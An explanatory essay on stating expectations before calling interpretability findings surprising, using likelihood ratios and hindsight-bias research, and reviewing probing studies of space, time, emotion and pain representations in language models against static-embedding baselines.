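# Stating what you expect a neural network to represent before calling a finding surprising

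## What makes a finding about a network surprising

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them step by step until the network performs well at some task. For a language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, the first and longest task is predicting the next piece of a text. Because engineers do not choose the weights themselves, they can build a network without knowing how it works. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out, mostly by examining the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer.

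Interpretability researchers often call a finding surprising. They are comparing a result with an expectation, but in many cases they record only the result. To check the claim, a reader would need to know what someone expected before seeing the result, how firmly they expected it, and what other accounts of the same network would have led people to expect.

### What researchers measure

For every input, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called an activation. A middle layer of a language model might produce 4,096 numbers for the word "mouse" and 4,096 different ones for "elephant". A pattern across these numbers that carries information about a property, such as the animal's size, is a representation of that property, even if no single number means anything by itself.

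To look for such a pattern, researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts the property from the activations. Suppose a researcher has a list of 500 animals with their adult weights (on a logarithmic scale, so that the whales do not swamp everything else). The researcher records the activation for each name and fits a linear formula to 400 of the animals: multiply each of the 4,096 numbers by a coefficient, add up the products and read the total as the predicted weight. With more coefficients than animals, the formula can fit those 400 perfectly by luck. The test is therefore how well it does on the other 100, and the usual score is R-squared:

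R² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe, summed) / (squared errors from always guessing the average, summed)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average. The score can fall below 0 on new items. The property is decodable if the probe predicts well for animals it was not fitted to.

A network may not use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. For example, an activation may carry the number of letters in a word without affecting the answer to a question about zoology. To test for use, researchers run an intervention, in which they change the activation and observe the output. In the animal example, a researcher could push the activation for "mouse" in the direction that raises the probe's predicted weight, then ask the model whether the animal fits in a shoebox. If the answer switches from yes to no, and pushes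 of the same size in random directions don't change it, the network probably uses something like that direction.

A static word embedding is much simpler than a language model. It assigns each word one fixed vector of perhaps 300 numbers, learned only from which words occur together. "Bank" gets the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. "Elephant" and "rhinoceros" get similar vectors because both occur near words like "herd", "horn" and "safari". Probes work on these vectors too, and anything a probe can recover from them can be learned from word co-occurrence alone, which makes static embeddings a useful comparison.

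Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which do not require choosing a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation *a* as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, *b* is a constant, and each *f* measures how strongly its direction is present. Training penalises both errors in the rewriting and having many *f*s above zero, so only about fifty of, say, 16,384 directions are active on any one word. A researcher then reads the texts on which a given direction is most active and, if nearly all of them mention bridges, labels the direction "bridges". The label is an interpretation of a sample of texts, and somebody else might have read the same sample differently.

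### Surprise and evidence

A result is surprising, in the sense that allows checking, when it had a low probability under an expectation that someone stated beforehand. Information theory supplies a scale for this. The surprisal of a result with probability *p* is

surprisal = −log₂ p

and its unit is the bit. A result with probability one half carries 1 bit, the surprise of a single coin flip. One with probability one eighth carries 3 bits, and one with probability one in a thousand about 10. For a score such as R-squared the probability has to belong to a range, because any exact value, to enough decimal places, is nearly impossible under every expectation.

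Surprisal measures how far a result departs from one expectation, but evidence depends on a comparison between two. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if hypothesis A is true divided by its probability if hypothesis B is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds a reader gives to A over B after the result equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio equals the surprisal under B minus the surprisal under A.

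A result can therefore be very improbable and still favour neither hypothesis. Suppose the "bridges" direction turns out to be number 9,071 out of 16,384. The surprisal is 14 bits, but the numbering depends on the random values from which the autoencoder started. The probability is one in 16,384 however the language model handles bridges, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

A result that hardly surprises people who hold one hypothesis can also be strong evidence against the rival hypothesis. In the shoebox intervention, suppose the answer should switch with probability 0.9 if the network uses its representation of size, and with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. When the answer switches, the surprise is 0.15 bits for someone who believed the network uses the representation and 3.3 bits for someone who believed it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of use.

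### A probe score and three hypotheses

The animal example can show how this works with more than two hypotheses. All the numbers are invented. Before running the probe, a researcher writes down three accounts of what it might pick up:

- *Model of the world.* Training has given the network a general scale of physical size, which covers animals, furniture and planets alike.
- *Word associations.* The activations reflect which words keep company with each animal's name, and heavy animals keep different company from light ones.
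- *Untrained network.* Training contributes nothing, and a network with random weights, a common null model, would score about as well, because traces of each name's spelling survive in its activations.

The researcher then gives each range of scores a probability under each account.

| R-squared on new animals | Model of the world | Word associations | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
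| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| above 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The probe reaches 0.6. An untrained network would produce this result with probability 0.02, a surprisal of 5.6 bits, so a reader who had compared the network only with an untrained one would be impressed. The likelihood ratio for a model of the world over an untrained network is 20. But the result has probability 0.40 if the network has a model of the world and 0.45 if it has word associations, a ratio of about 0.9. The score therefore gives almost no evidence on which of these two the network has, the question most people would care about, and it slightly favors word associations.

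Suppose the reader began with probabilities of 0.3 for a model of the world, 0.5 for word associations and 0.2 for the untrained account. Multiplying each by its entry in the table gives 0.12, 0.225 and 0.004. These add up to 0.349, the overall probability the reader should have given to the result, so the surprisal is 1.5 bits, between that of one coin flip and two. Dividing each product by the sum gives the new probabilities of 0.34, 0.64 and 0.01. The probability of a model of the world has risen slightly, but only because the probability of the untrained account has fallen from 0.2 to 0.01.

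A second reader, who started at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, would end at 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01. Although the two readers still disagree about what the network contains, they accept the same table, so they agree about how much the result should change their beliefs. That agreement makes such a table worth writing down even among people with very different hunches.

It also shows where to look next. A score above 0.7 would have favoured a model of the world over word associations by four to one. A different experiment might also separate the two accounts. Suppose the researcher plans to train the same kind of probe on static word embeddings. She gives a probability of 0.8 that their score will come within 0.1 of the network's if word associations explain the network's score, and 0.2 if either of the other accounts does. The embeddings do come that close. The first reader's probability for word associations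 rises to 0.88, and the probability for a model of the world drops to 0.12. This comparison was easy to run, and it changed the reader's probabilities more than the R-squared of 0.6 that had looked like the discovery.

### Why memory cannot supply the expectation

All of this needs probabilities from before the result, because a result can seem obvious once one has heard it. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld demonstrated this in a 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, a large study of American servicemen in the Second World War. He listed statements as if they were its findings, asked why anyone should spend money on establishing such obvious things, and then revealed that every statement was the opposite of what the study had found. The statements, as quoted in Grogan-Kaylor's *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, included that better educated men showed more psycho-neurotic symptoms,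 that men from rural backgrounds were usually in better spirits than city men, and that Southerners stood the heat of the South Sea Islands better than Northerners. Each is easy to explain. For example, *The Anti-Predictor*, a Scientific American interview with the sociologist Duncan Watts, explains the supposed good spirits of country men by their being used to hard work and rough living.

Lazarsfeld's trick was slightly unfair, because the real finding about climate was that Southerners adapted no better than Northerners, which is a null result rather than a reversal. He also didn't measure anyone's reaction. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured such reactions in 1975, in experiments on what came to be called hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known result as more predictable than it was.

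Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes three experiments with students at Israeli universities. In the main one, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Before group then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Four After groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each After group was told a different outcome, so three of the four added sentences were false. The After groups also gave probabilities, and were asked to base them on the information in the passage.

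Students who read the story without an ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. False endings also raised the estimates. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those given no ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with two war or riot stories and two psychotherapy cases, for a total of 24 comparisons. Students gave the reported outcome a higher probability in every comparison, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it. It also changed which facts they thought had mattered. Students told of a British victory rated the importance of British officers having "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha victory.

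Some of this could be reasonable. As Fischhoff concedes, a person who learns who won a war has learned something about wars of that kind, and may rightly revise their estimates. So in a second experiment, 80 students were given the endings but told to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. They could not do so, and still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than the Before groups had, a gap not significantly smaller than the original 10.8. A third experiment asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. They could not set the ending aside for this task either, and the gap was 8.7 points.

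The case closest to a researcher looking back on a result is a study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to write down the probabilities of possible events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall those probabilities. Participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

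Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) had people judge how predictable the results of scientific experiments were. Those who knew the results tended to think they had known them all along. Having them consider how the research could have come out differently reduced this effect but did not remove it.

Hindsight bias is well known, but its size is uncertain. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 people, finding a difference of 0.60 standard deviations between groups. The other two attempts failed. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when all comparisons were pooled. Pinto (2024) reports a null result in nearly the same words and may rest on the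 same data. For judgments about experiments, FORRT's entry for *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists only one replication, also by Chen and colleagues, which succeeded with 608 people and an effect of 0.40. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that the bias occurs in a wide variety of laboratory and real settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

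Writing expectations down is useful even if hindsight bias is small. Hindsight makes results look expected, so it would lead a reviewer to dismiss a real discovery as obvious. A researcher who wants a finding to matter has a motive to err the other way and remember having expected less. If the two disagree and neither wrote down what they expected, they have no record to check either memory against, even if one is accurate.

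### Prediction against accommodation

A dated expectation also shows whether a hypothesis came before the result or was made to fit it. Philosophers call a result accommodated if the theory was built to fit it. Since the nineteenth century they have disagreed about predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory than an accommodated result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the disagreement to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. Mill thought such successes "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and saw no reason for scientists to give them much weight.

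John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill. He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data was usually led to it by other grounds, and that those grounds add support. If the hypothesis was only a guess, he argued, proposing it first adds no support.

The most extreme predictivist position is that a theory gets no support from facts it was built to fit. Ronald Giere defended it on the ground that such facts never had a chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson replied with an example in which someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, with replacement, finds that some fraction are black, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to that fraction. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built to fit them. Most philosophers now regard Giere's position as untenable, according to Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism*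 (forthcoming in *Synthese*).

Going by dates alone also gives odd results. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity, yet physicists took it as strong confirmation of the theory. The usual fix is to ask whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory, regardless of when the fact became known. Jarrett Leplin and others object that it is strange for a theory's standing to depend on what its author was thinking.

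A more moderate predictivism avoids much of this. It holds that whether a claim came before the data doesn't matter in itself, but that a successful prediction is often a sign of something that does. Maher (1988) gave the best-known argument for this view in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, using the example of a coin flipped 100 times. One person watches the first 99 flips, recites the irregular sequence and adds that flip 100 will be heads. Another announces all 100 results before any flip, and the first 99 prove correct. Both now assert the same sequence, but nearly everyone would bet on heads only in the second case.

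Likelihood ratios explain why predicting 99 coin flips is better evidence of a reliable method than reciting them afterward. The chance of guessing all 99 is 1 in 2⁹⁹, roughly 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even someone who had put the odds of a reliable method at one in a billion should become almost certain of it. Reciting flips one has watched is equally easy with or without a method, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of predicting the next flip correctly is still about one half. Marc Lange later altered the example so that the 99 flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. The person who watched then seems just as credible as the person who predicted, because the pattern alone is a reason to expect the next flip to follow it. If Lange is right, proposing a regularity after seeing the data weakens the support for it only slightly when the regularity is simple, but greatly when it looks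 arbitrary.

The moderate view is enough for work on networks. Someone who reports that animal weight is decodable with an R-squared of 0.6, plus or minus a margin, is like Howson's ticket-drawer, and taking the estimate from the data does not weaken it. A researcher might instead try many things, find a striking shape in one of them, and then propose a theory of why the network should contain that shape. The theory may be true, but its fit to the shape is no evidence that the researcher's method reliably finds true theories.

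### Recording the hypothesis first

In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", for presenting a theory formed after seeing the results as though it had come first. The practice is objectionable because it hides that order. A related practice is p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the one that crosses the threshold for statistical significance. If 20 independent tests each have a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

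Probing provides many opportunities for this. Reading activations from 32 layers at three positions in the sentence, with two kinds of probe, gives 192 scores for a single property. If a researcher reports only the highest, the column for the untrained network in the table above is wrong, because the chance that at least one of the 192 scores falls between 0.5 and 0.7 may be far larger than 0.02. A larger chance lowers both the surprisal and the likelihood ratio. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many scores there were.

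Choi gives a toy example with coin flips. A report lists 20 flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. But the plan called for 35 flips, and the full sequence showed no unusual pattern before someone dropped 15 of them.

Preregistration means recording a research plan before seeing the data, in a time-stamped document that states the hypotheses, the analysis and the rule for deciding what counts as success. In a stricter form, the Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before the researchers collect any data, so a dull result is not grounds for rejection. Neither format ensures that researchers follow the plan, and in psychology they often depart from what they registered.

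A registration separates exploratory work, which searches data for hypotheses, from confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. Data that suggested a hypothesis should not also be used to test it. In the animal example, a researcher could try all 192 combinations on the 500 animals, pick the best, write it down with an expected range, and then run it once on 200 animals not used in the search. The search is legitimate and often the more interesting half of the work, and it is misleading only when someone reports it as a test.

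Finnur Dellsén argues instead that people who have committed to a prediction have more reason to tamper with the data than people who fit a theory afterward, because they badly want the prediction to come true, while someone fitting a theory afterward can use any result. Choi answers that a registered plan removes much of the opportunity to tamper, because it commits the researcher to a sample and an analysis. That reply is fair as long as the plan really did come first. When a network's weights are public, a researcher can run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register the plan the next morning, and the time stamp will look the same as if the plan had come first.

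## Places, dates, pain and emotions decoded from language models

The animal-weight probe was a made-up example, but researchers have run very similar experiments on real models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on a language model's activations to predict where places are and when historical figures died. They asked whether a language model trained only on text learns an enormous collection of "superficial statistics" about which words go together or a coherent model of the world that the text describes. They concluded that their results supported a model of the world.

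Three years later, *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) ran the same probes on static word embeddings, which contain only statistics about which words appear together, and recovered much of the same information. Barenholtz found something similar for two newer claims, about emotions and pain. Gurnee and Tegmark had not said how well static embeddings should do, so readers could not tell how much of the original scores was surprising.

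### A map of the world from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names. Three contained places: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contained items with dates: 37,539 historical figures, 31,321 songs, films and books, and 28,389 newspaper headlines. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and through a smaller family called Pythia. For every layer they saved the activation at the name's last token (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes).

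Their probe was ridge regression, a linear fit that discourages large coefficients. If each row of a table *A* holds the activation for one name, and the same row of *Y* holds that name's latitude and longitude, the probe is the set of coefficients *W* that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second grows with the size of the coefficients, which makes it harder for the probe to fit individual names by luck. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

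The probe on Llama-2-70B reached an R-squared of 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.84 for the year of a historical figure's death when tested on names it had not seen. The lowest score was 0.36, for places in New York City. The probe on the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 7 billion weights, reached 0.88 for places worldwide and 0.79 for year of death. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe scored only slightly better. A plot of the predicted coordinates looks like a slightly smeared map of the world.

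### Stated and unstated expectations

Gurnee and Tegmark state some of their expectations in the paper. They expected the New York City places to score lowest because most of them are obscure, and they expected Llama-2 to contain a nearly separate direction for membership of each country. They were surprised by how far the scores fell when they put ten random tokens in front of a name, and less surprised that writing the names in capitals also lowered them. These remarks all appear next to the results, without probabilities or any record from before the experiment. They also leave out the R-squared to expect from superficial statistics alone, which is the number a reader most needs.

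Their expectation about countries greatly affects how to read the map. As they point out, a probe could take one direction per country, multiply each by that country's latitude and add up the results. Every place would then land at the centre of its country. The plot would still look like a map, but the geography would come from the coordinates used to train the probe, and the model would represent only which country each place belongs to. A high score was therefore likely under both hypotheses and is weak evidence for either.

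Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time from the probe's training and then tested the probe on it. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing from training. For historical figures, withholding a century barely changed the error (0.115 to 0.119). The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space, and concede that a hierarchy of overlapping regions could produce the same result.

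Researchers could have used earlier work to estimate roughly what to expect from word statistics. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities with latent semantic analysis, which builds word vectors from counts of the words that appear in the same texts. In 2012, Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Others later predicted the coordinates, population and GDP of countries and cities from Word2Vec, a widely used set of static embeddings.

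In the closest precedent, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared language models with real geography. They found that the models encoded only limited geographic information, with larger models doing best. They suggested that models could learn this information from higher-order co-occurrence, or patterns among words that share neighbours even if they rarely appear together. According to Barenholtz, the language models that Liétard and colleagues tested predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec did.

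Gurnee and Tegmark cite these earlier studies and respond that they covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They add that the largest model Liétard and colleagues tested had 345 million weights, about a two-hundredth as many as Llama-2-70B. These are good reasons to expect higher scores from Llama-2, but they give little indication of how static embeddings would do with tens of thousands of places to learn from, and Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on their own lists.

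### The same probes on static embeddings

Barenholtz used two of the six lists, places worldwide and historical figures, and kept the original split into training and test names. Instead of activations, Barenholtz gave the probe vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, three standard sets of static embeddings with 300 numbers per word. For names of several words, the probe received the average of the word vectors.

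These averages of static embeddings gave an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The smallest Llama-2 model scored 0.88 and 0.79.

Word statistics contain information about where places are, which may seem odd. To see how, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors are most similar to the names of places further east, west, north or south. The names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Southern place names were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". No single word gives a place's coordinates, but similarity to some words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. Other researchers have shown mathematically why word statistics produce map-like layouts. Barenholtz picked the strongest correlations out of nearly 16,000 words, so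 they illustrate the idea but do not test it.

Averaging the vectors of the words in a name is a crude way to represent a person or place, because "Carl Sagan" becomes a blend of everyone called Carl and everyone called Sagan. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the other articles it is linked with. Wikipedia2Vec had vectors for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The table compares all the methods on the same test names.

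| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, words averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
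| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R-squared on coordinates, and Barenholtz found no statistically significant difference between the vectors and Llama-2 on year of death. Llama-2 is still clearly ahead on places, with less than a third of the article vectors' typical error. Pythia's typical error is half that of the vectors despite the similar R-squared, probably because R-squared squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh many precise predictions.

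The article vectors also have an unfair advantage. Someone has already identified which Carl Sagan the name refers to, whereas a language model has to infer it. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as does the place list. An article about a town usually links to its region and country, so its vector probably records the town's location more directly than ordinary prose would. Barenholtz accepts most of this and calls the article vectors an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to reach most of the score once the right entity is known.

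A prediction about "static embeddings" is too vague to test unless it specifies which ones, because the result can depend on that choice. Under the rule in the animal example, the odds of the word-association hypothesis rise by a factor of four if static embeddings come within 0.1 of the network, and fall by the same factor if they don't. With averaged word vectors, the gap to Llama-2 on coordinates is 0.29, so the odds would have fallen. With article vectors, the gap on year of death is about 0.01, so the odds would have risen, but the gap on coordinates is 0.11, just over the threshold, so there they would have fallen.

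### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz next examined how well a predictor could score on these lists with only coarse information. If it received only the correct country of each place and always guessed the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data, it would score 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude, well above Llama-2. A predictor that received only the century of a person's death would score 1.00 to two decimal places. R-squared on these lists therefore measures almost entirely whether the probe puts places in the right country and people in the right century.

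A map should also show where places lie within a country. To measure this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated what was left. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the highest correlation any method achieved in ordering the figures was 0.14, for the article vectors. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the model's average for the place's country, removing all detail within countries, the R-squared for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

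Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage is mostly in coarse sorting. Richer word associations could plausibly provide this advantage, because places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, and texts about people from the same century mention many of the same events.

But the correlations within countries are low partly because of how the probe was trained. Since 96% of the variation lies between countries, predicting the remaining 4% correctly improves the fit only slightly. Barenholtz then subtracted from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the remainder. This probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After Barenholtz also subtracted what static embeddings could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.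 Llama-2's activations therefore contain a fair amount of information about where a place lies within its country, most of which is not linearly available in static word vectors. This is probably the best evidence in either paper that a model represents location in finer detail than a list of countries, though a list of states and provinces would also produce these correlations.

Withholding whole continents was a harder test than withholding countries, and every method failed it. With each continent left out in turn, even Llama-2 predicted the missing coordinates worse than their average would have, with an R-squared of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is evidence against a map with straight, uniform axes that a linear probe could extend to new territory, but weaker evidence against a curved or stretched map. For dates, Barenholtz withheld blocks of years that each contained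 a fifth of the figures. The language models predicted these dates only weakly, with Llama-2 scoring 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, but all the static embeddings scored below zero.

Static embeddings take little compute to run as a control, but researchers still use other controls. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) draw a line from the output vectors of early texts to those of late ones, and find that other texts fall along it in roughly chronological order. They present this as a further indication of grounded representations of the real world. As a control, they draw the line between randomly chosen texts, which tests whether the order could be noise. This control cannot test whether the order comes from word associations, because vocabulary also changes over time, including over the thirty years of presidential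 speeches in one of their datasets.

### Stories that never name the emotion

Claims about a model's internal states are harder to check than facts about the world, which can be looked up, and people care more about whether they are true. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer Anthropic, contains representations of emotion concepts that influence its behavior. They stress that this does not imply any subjective experience.

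One might expect such representations, the paper adds, because predicting what a character in a text will do next is easier with some record of what the character feels. Anthropic's shorter summary on its website, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), likewise suggests that it may be "natural" for models to develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. These expectations specify a direction but no size. The paper mentions "shallow pattern-matching" as a rival hypothesis but doesn't say what results that hypothesis would predict.

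To find the representations, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each pairing of an emotion with one of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. This gave a direction for the emotion, from which they removed patterns common in neutral text. They told Claude not to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym, so that the direction would capture the concept and not the word.

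Barenholtz argues that banning an emotion word from the stories leaves in the words that usually appear near it. One of the published stories about desperation is about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and whose wife has left him. The story doesn't use the word "desperate", but it contains many of the words that usually accompany it.

Anthropic had not released the full set of stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories covering 12 emotions, which another model had written under the same instructions for an independent replication. Directions built from averaged static vectors assigned new stories to the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Even the static vector for the emotion's name, used without any stories, got 28 to 33% right. In a further test on Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained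 an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about one percentage point, so a ban on naming the emotion does very little to exclude word associations.

This result doesn't show how large Claude's advantage over static embeddings is, because Barenholtz had no scores for Claude on these 709 stories. Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a better control, in which they kept the wording almost constant. In one template, a user reports having taken some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain, and only the number changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion directions responded to the dose. Changing one number hardly alters an average of word vectors, so static embeddings don't readily explain this response. Barenholtz agrees that the baseline can't address this test, and names it as one of the places where researchers are most likely to find evidence about the model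 itself.

### Sentences about pain

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) makes a similar claim about pain in 25 open models from five families. Its main dataset has 200 sentences, half about painful situations and half about other things, such as fear, anger or a pleasant bodily sensation. "The knife slices into my finger" is a pain sentence, and "The footsteps behind me get closer" is a control for fear. The pain direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, again with some cleaning.

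The direction's score is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence lies further along it than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. On sentences that weren't used to calculate the direction, the 25 models reached 0.91 to 1.00. On a second dataset, built from a rigid template in which only one or two key words changed, they reached 0.85 to 0.94.

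Sentences matched for length and structure still differ in their key words, and "slices" usually appears near different words than "footsteps" does. An independent review tried to separate the sentences with simple keyword methods, reached at most 0.73 and concluded that vocabulary did not explain the separation. However, a keyword method treats two words as unrelated unless both are on its list. Static embeddings give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours, and with them Barenholtz reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the main dataset, closing about half the gap between the keyword methods and the language models. The embeddings did much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which the language models managed in every case.

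Tagliabue and colleagues also needed to show that their direction was specific to pain rather than distress in general. They measured its cosine similarity to other directions, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. But they had made the pain direction by subtracting an average that included the fear and anger sentences, which nearly guaranteed a low similarity to those directions. In a revised version, they built all the directions by subtracting neutral sentences instead, and the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The similarities rose in the same way for static embeddings, from near zero to between 0.54 and 0.61 for fear. The original low similarities were likely under nearly any account of what the models contain, so they are almost no evidence for one account over another.

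Tagliabue and colleagues tested this baseline in the third version of their paper, where they thank Barenholtz for the idea. They confirm that static embeddings separate pain sentences from controls, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, but conclude that statistical correlations between words alone cannot account for two properties of the language models. First, the pain directions from the two datasets are more similar in the language models (0.61) than in the embeddings (0.14 to 0.30). Second, the language models distinguish who is being harmed. Conversations in which a user insults or manipulates the model score about one standard deviation higher on the pain direction than conversations in which the user describes their own suffering, while in the embeddings this gap ranges from −0.44 to 0.30.

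That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. An average of word vectors ignores word order and cannot represent who is speaking to whom, so it would miss the gap whether or not the language models represent pain. The comparison rules out fixed, averaged associations, but not a model that tracks associations in context and predicts, for example, that a person who has just been insulted will give a hurt reply.

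In a more informative control, Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves ("You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot"). The score fell by 0.39 to 0.51 although most of the wording stayed the same, so the direction depends on the target of the words as well as the vocabulary. When they swapped the roles of user and assistant throughout, the gap remained almost as large, at 0.98 compared with 1.07. This is consistent with a direction that tracks whoever is about to reply, but they say their tests cannot distinguish this from a representation of the model's own pain.

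Among 21 kinds of conversation, those about a user's physical pain, such as a broken arm or a kidney stone, scored lowest in the language models. The paper suggests, in an explanation formed after the results were known, that a system without a body may have little use for representing bodily pain. But the same conversations rank between 16th and 21st in the static embeddings used as a baseline, where having or lacking a body cannot matter, so the low rank alone is not good evidence for that explanation. The low rank may still have different causes in the two systems, because changing pain sentences from "I" to "he" or "she" lowers the score sharply in the language models and mostly does not in the embeddings.

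### What happens when researchers change the activations

Static embeddings produce no behavior, so they cannot reproduce the effects of an intervention. All three original papers include interventions, and Barenholtz does not dispute them.

Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose outputs follow dates or locations. Fixing the output of one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that Llama-2 predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. When they set a "space neuron" to zero, the model became worse at predicting certain words. In five of the ten passages with the largest effect, the missing word was "Europe", as in a sentence about one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The model evidently uses this neuron, but a list of regions would also include a neuron that marks places as European, so the result does not favour a map over a list.

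Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding the direction for "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a direction closely matched that direction's earlier correlation with preferences (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the model uses the directions, but it doesn't establish what they represent. Adding a set of word associations could also change a choice, and other researchers have proposed that emotion directions work through vocabulary.

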